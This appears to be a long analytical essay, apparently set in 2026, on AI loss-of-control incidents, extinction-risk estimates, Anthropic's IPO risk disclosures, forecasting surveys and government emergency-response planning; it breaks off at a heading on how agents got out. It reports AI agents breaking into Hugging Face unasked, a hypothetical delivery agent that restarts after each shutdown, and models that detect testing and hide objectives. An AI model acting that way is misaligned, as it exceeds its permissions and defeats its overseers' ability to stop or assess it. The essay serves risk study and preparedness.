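Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in September 2026, after a summer of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many AI safety researchers saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, while many cybersecurity specialists blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan thought both groups had a point. They argued that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem" and will require better methods as the agents improve.

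They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They also call for research into new control methods, for practical tools based on existing ones, and for organisational governance standards that would ensure companies use them. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability.

This gives market forces a smaller role than the 2025 essay did. Two of the leading developers had strong commercial reasons to control their systems, and their agents still escaped their control. Liability would make such failures more expensive, but it can't deter a company from taking a risk if nobody would be left to sue. Kapoor and Narayanan's programme would also need money, staff and rules in advance, so even they, two of the best-known critics of planning around takeover, have to plan for loss of control.

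Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) is sceptical for a different reason: it objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. "Rogue" does suggest a servant turning on its master, and it draws attention away from the company that built a leaky test environment. The complaint about language is therefore fair, but people can still lose control of software that has no motives.

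Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, cites the worm that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988. It copied itself to about 6,000 computers within a day, roughly a tenth of the internet, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. Computer experts then set up an emergency response team. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this kind of resilience, and it had a good chance of working because the worm couldn't stop anyone from unplugging a computer.

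## The dispute over extinction probabilities in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him within minutes and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

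AI researchers had shared figures like this for years under the name p(doom), mostly among themselves. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing to build a "death machine". Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks frightening and said AI needed guardrails. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

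Neither man thought existing systems could wipe people out. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger wrote that present models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon told CNN that the worst current models could do was hack into things and damage infrastructure. But IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Losing control by then is a different claim from dying by 2030, and a planner would need different measures for each.

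### Five numbers for different events

Newspapers and websites soon listed Hubinger's figure beside older ones from better-known people, though they were not all estimates of the same thing.

| Person | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Next few decades |
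| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | Not given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not given |

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's estimate shows how easily these meanings are confused. He had told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going really, really badly. By October, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, was describing Amodei's range of 10–25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. If half of the outcomes Amodei had in mind would leave survivors, his 25% implies a 12.5% chance of extinction.

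The period matters too. A 10% risk over ten years works out at about 1% a year if it is spread evenly. A 15% risk over 30 years, which is one way to read Hinton's range, is about 0.5% a year. Hubinger's figure is therefore roughly twice as alarming as Hinton's, although it looks lower. (The risk would not really be spread evenly, because Hubinger expects it to come from systems that don't exist yet.)

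Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives an extinction probability is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. But in a BBC interview reported in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number is based on neither science nor research. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Hinton replied that he wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen, and that he wasn't making a prediction. He said you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Aidan Gomez of Cohere shares Huang's objection, which applies equally to anyone who says the risk is negligible. The car comparison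 makes Hinton's figure seem slightly better founded than it is, since people know how often cars roll over.

### The charge of fear marketing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some people suspected that the warnings were good for the share price. A company that says its software might escape human control also implies that the software is very powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that she was shocked, but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

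*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that editors at the technology site TechCrunch discussed a subtler version of the claim that the warnings are publicity. Kirsten Korosec thought that many of the researchers were probably sincere, but that their warnings also advertised what the models could do, and that investors might value a company more highly because its products sounded dangerous. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the year's incidents made the companies seem unable to control their own models, which did not look like polished publicity.

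Coxon had denied in his original thread that this was a marketing stunt, saying that executives generally toned down their fears for the press. He had also given up his job, which is some evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Axios journalists who had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months found them increasingly alarmed. Those employees see models before the public does, so their alarm carries some information, but they also work among people who share it.

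Anthropic can sincerely believe its claims and also benefit from them commercially, so showing one does little to disprove the other. A better test is what the company told investors when it had to put those claims in a legal document.

### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and devoted 93 of the 335 pages, or about 28%, to risk factors. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer and had sold shares in June, devoted about 14% of its filing to them. American companies have to disclose risks to potential investors and commonly produce long lists, as the finance professor Jay Ritter observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies mention human extinction much less often.

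Anthropic heavily qualifies the passage on extinction in its IPO filing. It says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it, or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It attributes these concerns to people inside the company as well as to researchers, regulators and others in the industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Among the risks to its business, it notes that even an accident at another company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, in a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

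The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down. He wrote that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, this is weak evidence against the crudest version of the marketing charge, which is that talk of danger is meant to impress investors. The evidence is weak because lawyers write prospectuses mainly to protect the company from lawsuits.

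Some of Anthropic's less dramatic admissions are more useful to a planner than a p(doom) figure would be. The company says its models may realise when they are being tested, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, an article on an earlier draft. As models get better at hiding their objectives, Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing part of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

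Anthropic does not say in the draft how much it spends on safety, but earlier in September it disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. The company describes economic harm in milder terms than extinction. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes it as expecting disruption like that from earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude", and reports that it has committed $200 million to studying the disruption with governments.

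On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83. The sale valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and the shares rose 17% on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). These figures give almost no evidence of what investors think about extinction, because nobody could spend the winnings from a bet on it. Even someone who believed Hubinger's 10% estimate, and assumed the shares would be worthless after extinction, would value them only about a tenth lower, which is less than the first-day rise.

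Other critics took the warnings seriously. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement entitled "MisAnthropic". Its signatories, who include two Nobel laureates and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape control while racing to build it first. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also signed, said in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company was boasting to investors about self-improvement as a competitive advantage. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

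Coxon had already written that his former colleagues at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. That belief would explain why people keep building something they fear, without assuming that the fear is marketing. It also means that their fear does not slow them down.

### What forecasters said before the panic

Researchers had been collecting estimates more carefully for years, with fixed definitions and deadlines. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt, a tournament run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term political and economic questions) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease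 and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

The organisers defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups closer together.

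Hubinger's figure is more than three times the experts' median and about 26 times the superforecasters', even though it covers ten years and theirs cover nearly eighty. However, the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts predate most of the relevant progress.

The tournament also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts' closer forecast is little reason to put more trust in their 3% estimate of extinction risk, because predicting AI's mathematical ability is different from predicting whether it would want to kill everyone. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought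 extinction was.

The institute also tried to find out why the camps disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and had them study each other's arguments for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

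The two groups understood each other's arguments fairly well, and their forecasts for the next few years were similar. Both thought very powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics expected people to adapt to it over a long time and wanted strong evidence before believing something so unusual, whereas the worried group thought that creating a more intelligent species was dangerous in itself. The gap nearly closed when they forecast the next 1,000 years, with the sceptics giving about a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group about 40%.

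The researchers also looked for cruxes, near-term events that would change people's minds. The best one was whether a body such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Answering that question would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups' estimates on average. The incidents of 2026 have given both groups more to argue about, but on this evidence the groups probably still disagree about the probability of extinction.

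### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research project in California, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey. About 15% of those invited to that survey took part.

Separate random groups answered three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the version about AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years, and also 5% for the version without the time limit. It was 10% for the third version, in which the same disaster happens because people can't control advanced AI systems.

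That last result is incoherent, because specifying a cause can't make a disaster more likely. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Since rewording the question doubled the answer, planners shouldn't base decisions on the difference between 5% and 10%.

| Who estimated | Event caused by AI | Period | Median |
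|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 12% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
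| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |

Medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. For the version with the 100-year limit, the mean was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. The mean is the right figure for calculating an expected loss if every respondent is treated as equally credible, but someone who suspects that the highest answers come from the people keenest to reply would prefer the median.

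These results are also out of date. AI Impacts collected the latest of them in 2023, when AI agents could do very little on their own. The figures made public in September 2026 can't replace them, because they came from three self-selected people at one company, Coxon, Hubinger and Marks. Marks's claim that senior staff are more worried would be valuable if someone tested it with an anonymous survey.

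### How much of p(doom) is takeover

A person can have a high p(doom) without thinking that an AI takeover is likely. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among several explanations.

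In two of the scenarios, AI takes over. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. In the other, many systems seek influence and eventually escape human control together. A third resembles gradual disempowerment, with AI pursuing goals that are easy to measure until people can no longer steer society towards what they really want. The fourth is a war made worse by AI, and the fifth is other deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also choose something else.

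No scenario came close to a majority. The researchers disagreed widely, were not confident in their answers and gave substantial weight to explanations that weren't on the list. Although they were selected for taking existential risk seriously, they did not treat the sudden rise of one superintelligence as the standard case.

The survey is too old to show what such researchers believe now, but dividing the probability by cause is still useful. If a planner accepts a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and attributes 40% of that to takeover, the probability of takeover is 4%. The other 6% comes from risks that call for arms control, biosecurity or political reform. A planner can't divide Hubinger's 10% this way without asking him, although his follow-up suggests he was thinking mostly of superintelligence.

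### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, worried that discussion of extinction takes up so much attention that little is left for job losses or data centres' energy use. Critics of the AI safety movement have said this for years. It is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. All then rated how much various risks worried them.

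Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes ordinary readers worry less about immediate harms.

A participant can give both risks the highest rating, but budgets and legislative calendars are fixed, so a committee with time for ten hearings can't hold ten on each. The experiments also measured people's reactions shortly after they had read a few headlines, while the critics are mostly worried about years of coverage and lobbying. Testing for that longer-term effect would require tracking hearings, bills and research grants, and estimating how they would have looked without the talk of extinction. Coxon's post might be a useful case to study because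 nobody in Congress could have planned for it.

The early signs from Washington are mixed. Senator Bernie Sanders called a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" within days, but he had already proposed both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, and evidently saw no need to choose between them. Discussion of extinction may even help other causes by getting AI onto the agenda, but it could equally take up the few weeks in which politicians are paying attention.

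### What the public fears most

Before September 2026, polls generally found more concern about misinformation and jobs than about AI wiping people out. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 66% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 56% about job losses. Among the experts Pew surveyed, the figures were 70% and 25%.

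Reuters and Ipsos found something similar in August 2025, when 77% of the Americans they polled worried that someone would use AI to stir up political chaos and 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

The three polls used different questions and scales, so their results don't form a ranking. The gap between 71% and 43% is still large, and it is consistent with what Hoes and Gilardi found. None of the questions was about a limited loss of control, such as an AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop. People may find that easier to believe than extinction, and a poll about extinction can't measure that belief.

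Until the week Coxon resigned, anger at AI in the United States had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Most people used AI as a slightly better search engine and found it modestly useful. They were now hearing from its builders that it might kill them, and many asked why anyone was still building it.

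## Degrees of loss of control and plans for responding

An AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop and an AI system that kills everyone are both examples of loss of control, but a government would need very different plans for them. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, propose three grades:

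- **Deviation.** An AI system does something people didn't want and causes some harm, but they can stop it easily and cheaply.
- **Bounded loss of control.** The system causes great damage. People can still contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control.** The damage is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues count only the bounded and strict grades as loss of control. They would call it a deviation if a shop owner's agent kept ordering stock overnight.

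### Pricing twelve disasters

The grades depend on an event's severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop further harm, regardless of whether the existing damage can be repaired.

Stix and colleagues used a dollar threshold to separate deviation from bounded loss of control. They took it from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, about $1.4 billion today. The same assessment set the threshold at only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A $500 million cyberattack on a power grid would therefore count as a national-level event under the assessment, while the same damage caused by an AI system acting on its own would count only as deviation.

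A cost of D dollars gets a score of 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points, so the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62 and extinction scores about 100.

The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to price.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI copies itself and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | Bounded |
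| Email software gradually makes people anxious and distrustful | $6 billion a year | Bounded |
| AI causes months of blackouts in America and Europe | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
| AI-directed weapons set off skirmishes in Southeast Asia | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| A security system locks staff out of hospitals and ports | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| AI helps terrorists to release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
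| People struggle to shut down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| AI releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| Four stories of human extinction, including *AI 2027* | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |

None of the 12 scenarios is a deviation, and Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for minor events. But people rarely write detailed scenarios about minor events, so the lack of deviations is weak evidence for how anyone should use the term.

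The prices also measure damage better than they measure loss of control. For the email software, the team assumed anxiety disorders would rise by one percentage point among American adults, and counted only the medical bills. This is a loss-of-trust scenario, and nothing in it suggests the software would resist being switched off. It still ranks above an AI system that copies itself, steals billions and harasses anyone who tries to stop it.

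The team used the same dollar estimate to score severity and persistence, so persistence has no independent measure. Suppose an AI system destroys $5 billion of data in a minute and stops as soon as someone unplugs it. The incident is severe but not persistent, yet this method would give it the same high score for both.

Dollar cost is no better a way to tell bounded from strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues valued a life at $50,000 when they priced the lethal virus, which they assumed would kill 25–35% of humanity. At the $10 million that American agencies use, the virus would cost at least $20 quadrillion, more than 35 times the price they gave for extinction. It would still be bounded because the survivors could rebuild. A planner therefore has to judge separately whether people could recover. A takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would presumably be strict,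 but they left disempowerment out because its effects are so uncertain.

### One incident at three sizes

Suppose a medicine wholesaler uses an AI agent to plan deliveries to pharmacies, and has told it to suggest changes but not make them. One Monday the agent cancels 3,000 deliveries to save fuel. A manager notices by lunchtime and withdraws its access. The company spends $200,000 on couriers, and the incident counts as a deviation with a score of 36.

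Now suppose most of the country's wholesalers use the agent, and its software treats every shutdown as a fault to repair. Staff switch the agent off several times, but it restarts each time. Pharmacies run short for six weeks, some patients die, and the wholesalers have to rebuild their systems. The total cost is $20 billion, which scores 70 and makes this a bounded loss of control.

A shortage of medicine would not kill everyone, however long it lasted. To reach the strict grade, the agent would have to gain power far beyond the wholesalers and keep harming people while they fought back. Wider use of the agent and a fault that is harder to fix would be enough to reach the bounded grade, but the strict grade would require a different kind of system.

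### What counts as loss of control

Official definitions differ on the smallest of these incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The UN's scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report in September 2026, similarly asked whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times.

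The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses a stricter definition. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), it requires that systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether cases with a slow and expensive recovery would count. The 2026 wording includes them.

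| Definition | Cancelled deliveries | National medicine shortage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN panel, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant loss of control to include the cancelled deliveries. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely. This reading is sensible because otherwise a company might have to treat every chatbot that disobeys an instruction as a systemic risk.

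Whether loss of control has already happened depends largely on how it is defined. The 2026 Safety Report concluded that existing systems couldn't cause it, according to Axios. They would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. In November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that significant loss-of-control events were already occurring, citing the July breach of Hugging Face. The Safety Report came out before that breach, but someone could accept Russell's description and still think the breach fell short of the report's definition.

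### Could AI kill everyone?

The strict grade matters only if AI could do that much damage. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a RAND study in which he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

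Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team couldn't rule out an AI using disease to cause human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal. The AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

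The third route was climate change. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that producing huge amounts of them in secret could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team found that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
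- control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating once there were no people to maintain it.

The attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The team thought somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most dangerous gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research, which would also help against other dangers.

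*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* calls the study's main conclusion, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, "vastly overconfident". One of its objections is that AI could steal money and hire people to do whatever it needed. That would make the third condition easier to meet, since people do many jobs without asking what they are for. The reply concedes that this is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

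The study is also less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. A system that sought lasting power would not need to aim to kill everyone, and could keep people alive to run the power stations. It would still need to control important physical systems and win people's cooperation, so these are the most useful conditions for a government to watch.

### Who would detect, decide and act

Developers would probably be the first to notice a loss of control, because they do most of the testing and monitoring. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that independent evaluators did little to check the developers' results. No one can properly monitor an open model once people have downloaded and changed it. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on 19 July 2026, six days after the Hugging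 Face break-in had ended.

Somani and colleagues found that the industry had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, which is an even more basic gap in decision-making. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They also recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider requiring incident reports.

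Gruetzemacher describes in more detail what would happen after the alarm. He separates response, which stops an incident already under way, from resilience, which people build beforehand. In a response, people first contain the system, then remove the threat before restoring the services that containment interrupted. If they restore services without removing the threat, they may restart the incident.

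He sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The table adds the roles that Somani and colleagues give to companies and governments. Neither source assigns every job, so some entries are inferences.

| Class | Response | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Isolate the system, at most within one data centre | The developer or operator | Its own staff |
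| **1** | Restrict networks or groups of data centres | Regulators or national security officials | Cloud and network companies, with foreign partners |
| **2** | Shut down critical infrastructure, including power | The highest political authority | Utilities, manufacturers and emergency services |

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from adversarial AI systems. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. He recommends handling these cases with automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, so he wants leaders to escalate step by step, with more senior approval each time, and to keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

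In the medicine shortage, the wholesalers would struggle to tell whether an agent that keeps coming back has a badly designed repair function or is trying to stay in operation. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that the lack of a way to recognise the difference is an important gap. He argues that response should still work when detection and verification are poor, but his Class 2 measures require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, which he admits may not be possible to obtain quickly.

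Circuit-breakers suit sudden accidents much better than gradual disempowerment, which Gruetzemacher also counts as an accidental loss of control. Gradual disempowerment happens over years and may never produce a sudden event that would trip an automatic switch.

Resilience comes in two forms. The first is meant to make recovery possible, though very expensive, in situations where people could otherwise never regain control, for example by making sure that they can always physically shut down large power systems. Gruetzemacher sees no point in a response plan for cases where recovery is impossible, so all the effort has to come before control is lost. The second form makes emergency shutdowns less harmful by protecting supplies of food, medicine and power.

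This second form could change what leaders are willing to do. Suppose an emergency network shutdown would cost $50 billion, and an uncontrolled incident would cause a further $1 trillion of damage, which the shutdown would halve. To minimize expected cost, a leader should order the shutdown if the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 50 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 10%. If better preparation reduced the cost of the shutdown to $20 billion, the threshold would fall to 4%. Leaders could then act on weaker evidence, but they would also order more shutdowns for false alarms.

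Gruetzemacher would ideally trigger each class of containment when the damage to society passes a threshold close to the cost of the containment. That could be too late if the incident is still growing. The threshold should apply to the damage that containment could still prevent, not the damage already done.

He also describes resilience as politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of some technical safeguards, but he notes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. He leaves out international coordination, which a country would need to contain a system running in several others.

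### Where planning is already official

Some governments already require companies to plan for loss of control. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers have to assess and reduce the risk. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report, according to Stix and colleagues. Companies need staff and procedures to meet these duties.

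American federal planning is less settled. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats to national security in three scenarios, including loss of control. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to assess how likely loss of control is. The bill defines loss of control to include any case where an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, so it might cover the cancelled deliveries.

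Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in October 2025 that the service needed to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He was not predicting a Hollywood-style disaster. His statement shows that MI5 takes these risks seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of preparation than a legal duty.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. But "AI security" could also refer to misuse by people, so the listing alone doesn't show that China is planning for systems that escape control.

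Banking regulators are working at a smaller scale, on rules that a bank could follow without taking any view on superintelligence. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India proposed that financial firms classify their models partly by how autonomously they act, and ensure that people can override or deactivate them.

It is still unclear how much legal duties help, which is why Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. A duty to report an incident also doesn't specify when the official who receives the report should order a shutdown.

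### From small incidents to the extreme case

Grading makes planning more practical because it matches incidents to the people who can deal with them. A wholesaler can handle cancelled deliveries and a health ministry can prepare for a medicine shortage without settling whether AI will cause extinction. Eight of the 12 priced scenarios are bounded, so a recovery plan would be useful in most of the disasters that researchers have described in detail. Jackson also expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which would give governments regular practice in responding to them.

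Using one label for all degrees of loss of control can make the extreme case seem better supported than it is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted about 340 loss-of-control incidents in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or 11.3 a day. Someone who reads that figure beside a story about extinction may conclude that the world has hundreds of near misses a month.

Stix and colleagues try to prevent this by refusing to call deviations loss of control, and they warn against "crying wolf". But they also say that some deviations may be early warnings. Gruetzemacher's categories also have unclear boundaries. He limits his framework to catastrophes, but Class 0 includes events that a developer can trivially stop without outside help.

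Planners can use small incidents to estimate how often larger ones will happen, but only if they know how quickly incidents become rarer as the damage grows. Suppose a typical incident in the British count costs $10,000, and the rate stays at 11.3 a day. If incidents that cost ten times as much are ten times as rare, one will reach the $1.4 billion threshold about every 34 years. If they are only three times as rare, about 14 will reach it each year. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither calculation is useful for estimating the risk of extinction, which depends on more than financial cost.

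Agencies' records would be more informative if they noted what each system did as well as what the incident cost. Agencies could reasonably start by recording which of RAND's four conditions the system met. The agent that cancelled 3,000 deliveries met none of them. An agent that hid its actions and persuaded an employee to restore its access would be much more worrying, even if it cost the company nothing.

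## The Hugging Face breach and planning after it

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI noticed something wrong on 19 July and linked its agents to the break-in the next day. By October, AI companies were rehearsing for a much worse incident, in which an attack cuts off banking or electricity and the public turns against AI.

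### How the agents got out

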